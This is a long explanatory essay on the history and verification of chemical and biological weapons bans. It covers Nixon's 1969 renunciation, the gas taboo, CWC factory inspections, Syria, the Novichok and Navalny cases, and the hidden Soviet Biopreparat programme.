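A weapon can be of little use to one country but very dangerous in the hands of another. During the 1960s, American forces secretly tested germ weapons over the Pacific. In *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's book for Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker, a historian of these weapons, argued that the trials had shown that germs could kill on a massive scale. He found it plausible that American planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb". If so, Nixon renounced germ weapons partly to persuade those countries, misleadingly, that such weapons weren't worth the effort.

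This is still an argument from self-interest, but it does not depend on germ weapons being useless. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads loses if a cheap alternative spreads, while a country with none might gain. The American reasoning therefore gave poor states no reason to give up germ weapons, although they could still want a treaty that bound their neighbours. Tucker's claim that the message was deliberately misleading is hard to prove because it concerns what officials privately believed. He returned to the subject in *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002), which also examines the decision's unintended consequences.

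The low value Washington placed on biological weapons also helps explain why the BWC has no inspectors. The United States had already given them up on its own and relied on nuclear deterrence, so it thought it would lose little if another member cheated.

### What happened to the stocks and laboratories

American stocks included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. The army destroyed its germ weapons over the next few years, many of them at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where it had made them. The Food and Drug Administration took over the arsenal's biological buildings for research into poisons. In 1971 Nixon announced that much of Fort Detrick would become a cancer research centre. The Nixon Foundation (2012), which promotes his legacy, says the base was turned over to cancer research, but the army's medical institute stayed there.

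Laboratories that can contain dangerous microbes are valuable to civilian medicine, so the government could close a weapons programme and still use some of what it had built.

A Senate committee under Frank Church reported in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox, against Nixon's order to destroy them. The CIA had worked with Fort Detrick for nearly two decades, partly on ways to assassinate foreign leaders. Germs that were too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield could still be useful for assassination, so the judgment that they had little military value didn't give every part of the government a reason to give them up.

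### Matthew Meselson and the scientists

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, did more than any other scientist to turn officials against germ weapons. In 1963 he worked for the American arms control agency and visited Fort Detrick. He has often recounted that an officer there told him germs would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States had less reason than any other country to want cheap weapons of mass destruction, since its advantage lay in weapons that few others could afford.

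He then helped organise a petition that about 5,000 scientists signed and sent to President Johnson in 1967. Its main requests were a policy review, a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first, and an end to chemical attacks on people and crops in Vietnam. These were narrower than the Nixon Foundation's description of the petition as opposing any future development of biological warfare.

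Meselson had more direct influence under Nixon because he knew Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague. According to the Nixon Foundation, the two met by chance in an airport and Kissinger asked for his views. Meselson gave him papers arguing that germ weapons were risky and of limited use. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists two that circulated privately, one on the Geneva Protocol in September 1969 and another on toxins in January 1970. Other outsiders also wrote to the White House. One told Kissinger in a letter of 25 August 1969 that a group discussing the review wanted a full study and debate before the administration announced its position.

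It is hard to say how much Meselson changed the outcome. Laird had asked for the review on his own initiative, and DuBridge's panel also wanted to give up offensive biological weapons. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger discussed the decision in his memoirs. Meselson probably made the renunciation quicker and more complete, but something similar would likely have happened without him. His main argument was also about military value, which gave officials reasons of national interest for doing what many of his fellow scientists wanted on moral grounds.

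Nixon saw political gains too. Wampler reports that Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff the next day to argue that Johnson could not have achieved this. Nixon thought it would give the liberals on his own staff something to think about.

### The taboo on gas

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, has made the best-known case that a taboo restrained governments. In *Norms and Deterrence*, an essay on chemical and nuclear weapons, he and Nina Tannenwald argue that nothing in the nature of gas explains why people treat it as worse than other weapons. High explosives and machine guns also kill horribly, and soldiers could protect themselves from gas better than from most new weapons of its period.

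On their account, chance played a large part in creating the taboo. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells that spread suffocating gas, before anyone had made one, and delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany broke with the ban in 1915 and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart.

After the First World War, chemical companies in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs on foreign chemicals, and the armies' gas departments did the same to survive peacetime budget cuts. Their campaign frightened the public, which strengthened the demand for a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use, although an expert subcommittee had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. Delegates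 accepted the ban partly because they believed they were only repeating older promises. The resulting treaty never took effect, but diplomats used its wording for the Geneva Protocol.

Companies that wanted governments to take gas seriously ended up helping to get it banned. American chemical manufacturers then lobbied against ratifying the Protocol, but by the 1990s their successors supported the CWC, partly because it would restrict trade with countries that did not join.

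The main evidence for the taboo comes from the Second World War, when the major powers in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use it on the battlefield. Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation, the usual explanation, doesn't account for why governments dreaded gas more than firebombing, which they practised on a huge scale. They also argue that armies were badly prepared for gas warfare because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

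Their example of American restraint against Japan is weaker than they suggest. They write that Japan posed no threat of retaliation and that gas would have been very effective against troops in the caves of the Pacific islands. But Japan had gas and used it in China, and until May 1945 American leaders also had to consider whether Germany would retaliate. The later wars on their list, such as Korea and the French war in Algeria, are better evidence of a taboo because the stronger side had little retaliation to fear. Vietnam supports their case only if tear gas, which the United States used there, is not counted.

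Price and Tannenwald also admit that the taboo protected some people more than others. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, it claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve to be ranked as a civilised nation. European governments could therefore disapprove of gas in wars with each other but find it less shocking in a colonial war.

### What Iraq's use of gas does to the argument

Iraq attacked Iranian forces with mustard gas from 1983 and nerve agents from 1984, causing tens of thousands of casualties. In March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of people, most of them civilians. A month later Iraqi troops used nerve agent as they retook the Faw peninsula in about two days. Better training and more tanks also contributed to that victory, so nobody can say exactly how much the gas achieved. But it clearly helped against poorly protected infantry, which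 is hard to reconcile with the idea that states ban only useless weapons.

The Iran-Iraq War also shows how little the taboo against chemical weapons restrained a government that thought it might lose. Other states did not punish Iraq severely. The United States wanted to prevent an Iranian victory, and it gave Iraq intelligence while knowing that Iraq was using gas.

Price and Tannenwald point out that Iraq didn't admit the attacks until the last year of the war, and even then its leaders said they supported the general rule and were acting to defend their territory. In July 1988 Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, told critics that they lived "on a civilized continent" and saw the matter differently. No Iraqi leader claimed that gas was a humane weapon, as an American senator had in the 1920s during the debate on the Geneva Protocol.

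*Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) makes a similar argument about Syria, where both sides denied using gas. In an interview for the history programme BackStory (*Rules of Engagement*), Price suggested that such denials reinforce the idea that using gas is abnormal. This argument would be untestable if obedience and every kind of violation strengthened the taboo, but open defence of gas as an ordinary weapon would be evidence against it, and Iraq stopped short of that. Denials prove less than Price suggests about what the users believed, because a government may lie for fear of sanctions or of losing foreign suppliers. In that case, the taboo matters mainly through other governments' reactions.

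Iraq's attacks gave states practical reasons to want a treaty. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western companies, which led exporting countries to form the Australia Group in 1985. The superpowers still had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons each. They agreed to cut these stocks in 1990, as the Cold War was ending, and in May 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation once the CWC was in force. By then a large tank war in Europe, the main reason for keeping the stocks, had become unlikely. Revulsion at Halabja and falling military need both favoured a treaty in the same period, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

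### Why Moscow decided the opposite

At about the time Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet leadership decided to expand its own programme using new genetic engineering techniques. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so having them cannot by itself make biological weapons seem pointless. The two governments may also have been judging different things, since American officials assessed the weapons they had, while the Soviet programme was meant to develop strains better suited to war than natural ones.

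The decision also counts against the view that scientists generally push governments towards restraint. Soviet biology lagged behind Western biology, and Zilinskas describes leading biologists who decided to "play the military card" to get genetic engineering established in their country. Like Meselson, they used their standing with officials, but they did so to get a weapons programme.

The taboo affected what Soviet leaders were willing to say. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that the country was "fully prepared" to answer gas or germ attacks in kind. His civilian colleagues considered this a gross indiscretion, because Soviet propaganda claimed that only capitalist states had such weapons. Decades later the leadership signed the BWC and secretly expanded its germ weapons program. Secrecy was also useful for ordinary military reasons, so the secrecy is weak evidence that anyone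 in Moscow thought germ weapons were wrong.

Wampler suggests that revelations about the CIA's hidden stock probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. But they came in 1975, too late to explain a decision made in 1969–71. They may still have confirmed Soviet suspicions. Nobody can settle what motivated the programme while the Soviet files stay closed. The former insiders who have spoken worked in the civilian branch and were not cleared to know how the leadership reached its decisions.

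### Military value against revulsion

Few historians now think the 1969 US decision to renounce biological weapons had a single cause. Public anger made the review urgent, and the nuclear arsenal made biological weapons easy to give up. It is hard to find a major power that gave up a weapon it still considered essential. Trabucco warns, with AI in mind, that efforts to ban a technology "usually collapse" once it becomes central to military power. Iraq and the Soviet Union are consistent with this pattern, since both wanted the weapons and pursued them despite their legal promises.

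Historians disagree about whether low military value and revulsion are separate causes. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies found gas less useful partly because they had not trained or equipped themselves to use it, and that they had not done so partly because gas was disreputable. If that is right, evidence of low military value is also evidence of the taboo. Sceptics can reply that armies have repeatedly overcome their distaste for weapons that won battles, as they did with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities.

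The American documents don't settle whether the objection was military or moral, because officials used the same words for both. Nixon justified renouncing biological weapons by citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences." That could mean that the weapons were unreliable or that they would kill people who had no part in the war.

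## How is a civilian chemical industry checked for weapons?

States that gave up chemical weapons kept their chemical industries, and some ordinary factories make chemicals that can be turned into poison gas in one or two steps. Under the CWC, governments report what their factories produce, and OPCW inspectors visit some of the factories each year. Chemical companies helped design these inspections and made sure they would reveal little about manufacturing processes. The system has run fairly smoothly at the factories, but most of the serious violations since 1997 have happened in places its inspectors do not visit.

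### Three schedules and everything else

The CWC bans any toxic chemical that someone holds for a hostile purpose, but inspectors need to know which factories to visit. An annex therefore sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, gives the criteria. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals can be used to make weapons but also have legitimate uses on a modest scale. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of mustard gas and a solvent in inks. Schedule 3 chemicals can also be used to make weapons, but industry makes them in large commercial quantities.

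A factory that makes none of these might still be able to switch to making them. The CWC therefore also covers plants that make large amounts of "discrete organic chemicals", a class that includes most carbon compounds. The threshold is lower for compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because nerve agents contain phosphorus, usually with sulfur or fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. The inspection thresholds in the table come from NACWC, the Indian authority.

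| Class | Example | Declare above, per year | Open to inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams produced | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Aspirin | 200 tonnes, or 30 with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

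Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and because it contains no carbon, the rules for declaring unscheduled organic chemicals don't cover it either. A company can make a million tonnes of it without telling the OPCW.

Each state may hold up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted uses. For example, doctors treat some cancers with tiny amounts of nitrogen mustard, and defence laboratories need nerve agents to test masks.

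### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a British company opens a plant that makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink manufacturers. That is well above both thresholds, so the company must declare its output and expect inspectors. It reports its output for the past year and its plans for the next to Britain's national authority, a government office that deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The government must send the OPCW the past figures within 90 days of the year's end and the planned ones at least 60 days before the new year. In 2025 it sent them on 18 March and 23 September.

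The OPCW first inspects a Schedule 2 plant of this size within a year of its initial declaration, according to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, which is written for Indian companies. The OPCW gives the government 48 hours' notice. A small team of inspectors, many of them chemists and chemical engineers, arrives with its own equipment. British officials escort the team to the site, where the manager describes the plant and its safety rules. The team then has up to 96 hours to check the declared figures and find out whether anyone is making a Schedule 1 chemical there or diverting any of the thiodiglycol.

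Much of this is bookkeeping. The raw materials the plant bought should account for the 40 tonnes it made, and its sales and remaining stock should add up to the same amount. If it bought enough for 60 tonnes, the manager has to explain the gap. The inspectors also follow the production line from the storage tanks to the loading bay. They would ask about air filters far better than an ink solvent requires, although a drug company might have good reasons for using the same filters.

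The team can also ask for a sample, which the plant's own staff take while the inspectors watch. The inspectors usually analyse it on site, with an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies each component from its fragments. They compare the results with the OPCW's library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. They can set the software to display only the matches, so that they don't see the identity of any secret additive that isn't in the library.

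Before leaving, the team discusses its preliminary findings with the company and the officials, and it puts them in writing within 24 hours. Its final report is confidential. The British government can add comments, and the report and any comments must reach the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the inspection. If something remains unclear, the director-general asks the government to explain it. If the explanation isn't good enough, the director-general can take the case to the Executive Council, which consists of 41 member states.

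Few inspections end with uncertainties. In 2013 two did, and 23 ended with issues that needed further attention, but inspectors met their aims at every site, according to OPCW (2014). Britain's five inspections in 2025 left nothing unresolved. Such results are good evidence that the declarations were accurate, but they provide little information about what a plant could make after the inspectors leave.

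### What the chemical companies wanted

By the late 1980s the chemical industry in most Western countries supported a ban on chemical weapons, partly because it was embarrassed by Iraq's purchases from Western firms. Companies could also see that a treaty was coming, and that diplomats with no experience of running factories might write unworkable rules. Industry representatives publicly endorsed a complete ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Several governments held trial inspections at working plants, where negotiators learned what an inspector needed to see and companies learned what they might lose.

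The CWC's limits on trade with non-members also gave chemical companies a commercial reason to support the treaty. In 1997 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main U.S. trade group, warned that U.S. companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the Senate rejected the treaty.

Companies worried most about industrial espionage, since a competitor could learn a great deal from a plant's temperatures, catalysts, yields or customer list. The treaty therefore includes an annex on confidential information that binds inspectors to secrecy even after they leave the OPCW. Plant staff take any photographs the inspectors want. The treaty also limits visits to Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants to 24 hours each and caps the number each country receives.

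The 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention bars samples from leaving the country for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection that he considers a threat to national security. The treaty contains no such right of refusal. If other members copied it, a government could keep inspectors out of a building where it was making chemical weapons.

Ordinary trade-secret protections hinder the OPCW much less. An inspector mainly needs to know whether certain molecules are present and whether the quantities add up, and can usually check both without learning the manufacturing process.

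### How many plants inspectors reach

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at unscheduled plants, 49 at Schedule 2 plants, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 plants. Members have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites in recent years, so inspectors visit about 4 per cent of them annually.

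The OPCW inspects some types of British chemical site more often than others. Between 2021 and 2025, about 70 British organisations a year declared unscheduled plants, and the OPCW inspected such plants 16 times in all. At that rate, a site would be inspected about once every 22 years. Schedule 2 sites, which are fewer and more worrying, would be inspected about once every eight years.

An annual one-in-25 chance of inspection would not deter a determined cheat, especially as inspectors would have to arrive while the evidence was still there. It matters more to a company that would have to involve dozens of employees and falsify years of accounts to cheat. Inspectors can also choose only from the sites that governments declare. By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared relevant facilities or activities for the previous year, and 20 of those states submitted their declarations late (OPCW,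 2025).

The number of inspections also depends on money and politics. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2014 (OPCW, 2015). It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 again for 2027. In March 2026 the director-general, Fernando Arias, warned that travel costs and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing that year's plan. In October his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was running out of money because the United States and others had not paid their dues on time. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* quotes her warning that it might have to "curtail core activities".

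### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine visits cover only declared sites, but the CWC also lets any member ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including a military base. The accused state cannot refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. As of late 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW had only rehearsed them.

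The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in its draft treaty of 1984. By 1991 its defence officials did not want foreigners walking through American bases, and it backed away from the proposal. Britain had meanwhile rehearsed inspections at its own military sites and worked out how to admit inspectors while hiding unrelated secrets. The treaty adopted this approach, called managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit sample tests to checking whether scheduled chemicals are present. It may also have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. But it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

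The host must admit inspectors to the site within 108 hours (four and a half days) of their arrival in the country. That is long enough to empty a small laboratory, though cleaning it completely is harder. In August 2025, eight months after the fall of the government that had run Syria's weapons programme, inspectors took a sample at an undeclared Syrian site that tested positive for a chemical warfare agent.

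No country has requested a challenge inspection, most likely for political reasons. The accuser has to know which building to name, may reveal its intelligence sources by naming it, and gives the accused a public victory if inspectors find nothing. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse the poison, which was much safer than asking it to search for a laboratory in Russia. Challenge inspections might still deter cheating even if unused, but every year without a request makes the threat less believable.

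### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The CWC's clearest success is the destruction of the old arsenals. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it held by Russia and the United States. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction. The treaty set a deadline of 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, and both countries missed it. Russia finished in 2017. The United States was last, and the OPCW confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the country had destroyed everything it had declared.

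Members also declared 97 factories that had produced chemical weapons. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. Inspectors still visit some of the converted factories. In China, crews are still digging up shells that the Japanese army abandoned during the Second World War. The crews had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items by the end of January 2026.

All of these totals depend on what governments declared, and one government lied.

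### Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. An international mission removed them, and in January 2016 the OPCW verified that they had all been destroyed. But the OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Its specialists held 27 rounds of consultations with President Bashar al-Assad's officials, who amended the declaration 20 times.

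The attacks continued after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW fact-finders identified 20 incidents in which chemical weapons were used or probably used: 14 with chlorine, three with sarin and three with mustard gas. Separate teams investigated who was responsible, and between them attributed ten attacks to the Syrian government and three to the Islamic State group. The latest finding, from January 2026, was that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on caves near Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The investigators' standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's. Assad's government denied using chemical weapons and refused to recognise the OPCW team identifying perpetrators.

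In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had imposed this penalty on any country. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and archives to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the Executive Council restored Syria's vote in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the munitions. The OPCW still has to visit most of the more than 100 other sites that may have been part of the programme.

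Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. Former weapons scientists told inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the authorities to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier, and opened an inquiry.

The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014, so its methods exposed the lie, but they did not lead inspectors to the hidden weapons until a war had removed the people hiding them.

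### Poisons that were on no schedule

Russia's declared stockpile included no Novichoks, the nerve agents used in the Salisbury poisoning. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison and noted its high purity, but did not say who had made it.

In November 2019 the members added four entries to Schedule 1, covering the Novichoks and some related agents. This was the first change to the schedules, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Russia had proposed some of the additions. Routine checks on these chemicals help catch careless mistakes by honest states but do little about a laboratory that a government has chosen not to declare.

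The lists also lag behind the development of new chemicals. In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, collapsed on a flight in Siberia. OPCW laboratories later found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on any schedule. It was still a chemical weapon because the convention's definition depends on a chemical's purpose.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body. This toxin occurs naturally in the skin of a South American frog, and chemists have also made it since the 1990s in a search for painkillers, which they abandoned because the margin between a useful and a dangerous dose was too small. According to the OPCW, it is more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Arias told the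 five governments that killing someone with it would break the CWC whether it came from a frog or a laboratory.

Russia rejects the accusation, and its investigators had earlier attributed the death to natural causes. The five governments' case rests on their own tests, since the OPCW has published no analysis of the samples. In October 2026, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the British government stated outright that Russia had used Novichok in 2018 and 2020, but called its use of epibatidine "highly likely". Finding the toxin in a prisoner's body would be strong evidence of murder, and the prison was under Russian control, but nobody has publicly identified the laboratory that supplied the toxin. By November 2026 the Executive Council had approved a plan to improve the OPCW's ability to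 analyse such toxins.

### Artificial intelligence at the OPCW

New software may make it easier to find poisons that no schedule lists. In December 2024 Arias set up a temporary working group on AI under the OPCW's scientific advisory board. The group's report was available to members by March 2026, though the board had not yet formally adopted it. The report covers laboratories that run automatically or under remote control, programs that predict the properties of molecules, and the reliability of the data behind them.

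In October 2024 the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2025 it introduced an AI platform that scans scientific papers, patents and news for relevant developments. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* also lists an October 2026 press release about work with China on the responsible use of AI in chemical safety.

This section treats AI as a tool for chemists and inspectors. A ban based on purpose would still cover new poisons suggested by an AI program, but inspections could miss them, because an instrument that displays only matches with a library would not reveal a molecule missing from that library.

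### Ukraine

OPCW teams have visited Ukraine three times at its government's request and have confirmed several instances of CS on the battlefield, without saying who used it. In 2018 the members gave the OPCW a standing mandate to identify perpetrators in Syria, but it would need a new decision to do the same elsewhere. In November 2026 the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero called for independent identification of the perpetrators in Ukraine as the next step. Russia asked for a technical visit of its own in July 2025 and was still discussing the terms with the OPCW eight months later.

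A more serious allegation concerns chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that farmers now use to fumigate soil. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), a digest from an Indian defence institute, reproduces a Kyiv Independent report that Dutch military intelligence had confirmed its use by Russian troops. Drones drop gas grenades into trenches and then attack the soldiers who run out. The OPCW's account of its three visits mentions only CS, so the chloropicrin claim still rests on national intelligence.

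### Where the chemicals came from

These cases differ in how far civilian industry was involved.

| Case | Chemical | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | Chlorine | Ordinary commercial supply |
| Syria | Sarin | Government weapons programme |
| Salisbury, 2018, and Navalny, 2020 | Novichok-type agents | State laboratory, according to Britain; Russia denies it |
| Navalny, 2024 | Epibatidine | Unknown; a small laboratory could make it |
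| Ukraine | CS | Stocks of riot control agent |
| Ukraine | Chloropicrin (alleged) | Unknown; the chemical is on Schedule 3 and in commercial use |

Chlorine is the clearest example of a civilian product that became a weapon, and no factory had to break a rule. The Syrian air force needed only the kind of cylinders that waterworks buy. Inspecting the producer would not have helped, because the violation began when the military took the cylinders. Much the same would apply to chloropicrin, since the OPCW checks how much a large plant makes but doesn't follow each drum to a farm. Members must tell the OPCW which riot control agents they hold, but not how much, so it can't tell from their declarations whether a stock is too large for police work.

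Making sarin or the Novichoks, by contrast, takes skilled chemists and a place to work in secret, and governments have both. The OPCW inspects state laboratories that members declare. In 2025 its inspectors visited Britain's only declared facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes, at the defence laboratory at Porton Down. They could not make a routine visit to a laboratory that a government had concealed. Only a challenge inspection would have allowed that.

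Industry played a larger part in these programmes before the treaty. The British government acknowledged in 2014 that British companies had sold Syria chemicals in the 1980s that were probably used to make its sarin. Export controls and declarations have since made such purchases harder, which is probably the system's main achievement besides destroying the stockpiles.

No member is publicly known to have been caught making chemical weapons in a declared civilian factory since 1997. Inspections may have deterred this, or governments may have found their own laboratories more convenient. Because inspection reports are confidential, outsiders cannot rule out that a few suspicious cases were resolved without being made public. The Soviet Union had earlier hidden a biological weapons programme inside what looked like a civilian industry.

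## How did the Soviet Union hide a weapons programme in civilian biology?

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme in a partly genuine civilian industry. Biopreparat, the organisation at its centre, made vaccines and antibiotics for Soviet hospitals, and many of its factories were ordinary drug plants. But its main research institutes were developing germs for use in war. The Soviet Union violated the BWC from the day it entered into force in 1975.

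Most of what outsiders know about Biopreparat comes from people who worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992, took the name Ken Alibek and wrote a memoir. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist who did not defect, also published a memoir. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) draws on interviews with former insiders and on papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee. The officers who ran the military side have spoken only to deny that the programme existed or that it was offensive.

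Defectors have reasons to make their knowledge sound important, and not all of Alibek's claims have held up. He wrote that the Soviet Union had prepared long-range missiles to carry germs to American cities, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that it never completed or tested such a weapon.

### How biologists won over the generals

Soviet genetics was weak around 1970 because the state had suppressed it for a generation. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the accepted theory of heredity, won Stalin's support in the 1930s with doctored crop data. Biologists could not openly teach or practise genetics until his fall in 1964, though a few directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences. Some Soviet biologists had therefore worked behind a cover story well before Biopreparat existed.

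Domaradskij recalled that by the late 1960s the germ weapons programme was also in trouble, producing so little that commanders considered closing it. Many of them thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, as Nixon's advisers did when the United States gave up its own programme.

The chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, aged about 36, and was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. Western laboratories were then learning to move genes between organisms. According to Zilinskas, Ovchinnikov probably concluded that only a military argument would persuade the leadership to pay for Soviet laboratories to catch up.

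Pasechnik said friends at the Academy had told him that Ovchinnikov put the case to the Central Committee in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, supposedly modelled on a physicist's letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum himself. Ovchinnikov is also supposed to have said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas warns that this remark may be apocryphal, though nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person behind the decision.

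Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the armed forces and found one in Yefim Smirnov, a general and former health minister. Smirnov headed the General Staff directorate responsible for germ weapons and was defending it against colleagues who wanted to close it. Genetic engineering let him argue that the old programme's failures did not show what a new one could do. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military planning and left most weapons decisions to the defence ministry, so a few committed people could have great influence.

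*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), written testimony for a committee of the US Congress, dates the Central Committee's approval of the programme to the end of 1971. The Soviet Union signed the BWC less than four months later. Zilinskas describes a top-secret government order in 1971 that gave priority to military biotechnology, and a 1974 order that promoted the same techniques in medicine, farming and industry.

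Some people who knew Ovchinnikov said he had no personal interest in weapons but wanted money and influence. The present director of the institute he once led still praises him for convincing the leadership. In an interview that Zilinskas quotes, the director described government decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985, and said that five Academy institutes had helped to carry them out. He called the purpose "biosecurity". The interview confirms that civilian institutes took part on a large scale, and is unusual because it comes from a Russian scientist who admires the project.

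A weapons ban alone does not remove the incentive that led these scientists to approach the army. That incentive also depends on whether scientists can get money for peaceful work without promising a weapon.

### American disinformation

The United States may have given the Soviet leadership another reason to go ahead. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive programme. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and that it stopped by the middle of that year. The false messages therefore reached Moscow while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case.

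Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but thinks it did not influence the Soviet decision. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. He also notes that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the American messages, and that Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed secret work.

The papers are weaker evidence than the interviews, since they date from 1986 to 1992 and can't show what leaders believed fifteen years earlier. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were less certain in their 2012 book. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they thought the operation may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had enough reasons of their own to want the programme, so Leitenberg is probably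 right that the messages did not cause it, though they could still have helped Smirnov silence doubters.

Soviet officials also sustained their suspicions of the United States without American encouragement. In August 1972 a delegation led by the Soviet health minister visited former American germ warfare buildings that the US government was turning into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB, the Soviet security service, briefed them that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Some of them thought the briefings were crude propaganda.

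### Inside Biopreparat

On 24 April 1974 the Soviet government department in charge of microbe-based manufacturing ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Two months later Biopreparat took over factories at Berdsk in Siberia and at Omutninsk, north-east of Moscow. The government had built both under Nikita Khrushchev, in the 1950s and 1960s, as civilian plants that could switch to making germ weapons in a war. The Soviet Union had therefore started hiding weapons capacity in civilian industry well before the BWC, which gave it a reason to hide research there as well.

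Biopreparat was officially part of civilian industry, but it took its orders from the defence ministry's 15th Directorate, which Smirnov headed. Generals formally in the reserves ran it for most of its history. Leitenberg lists Biopreparat as one of four main parts of the Soviet programme.

| Part of the programme | Main role |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Weapons institutes, stockpiles and the test site on an island in the Aral Sea |
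| Biopreparat | New strains for use against people, under the code name Ferment |
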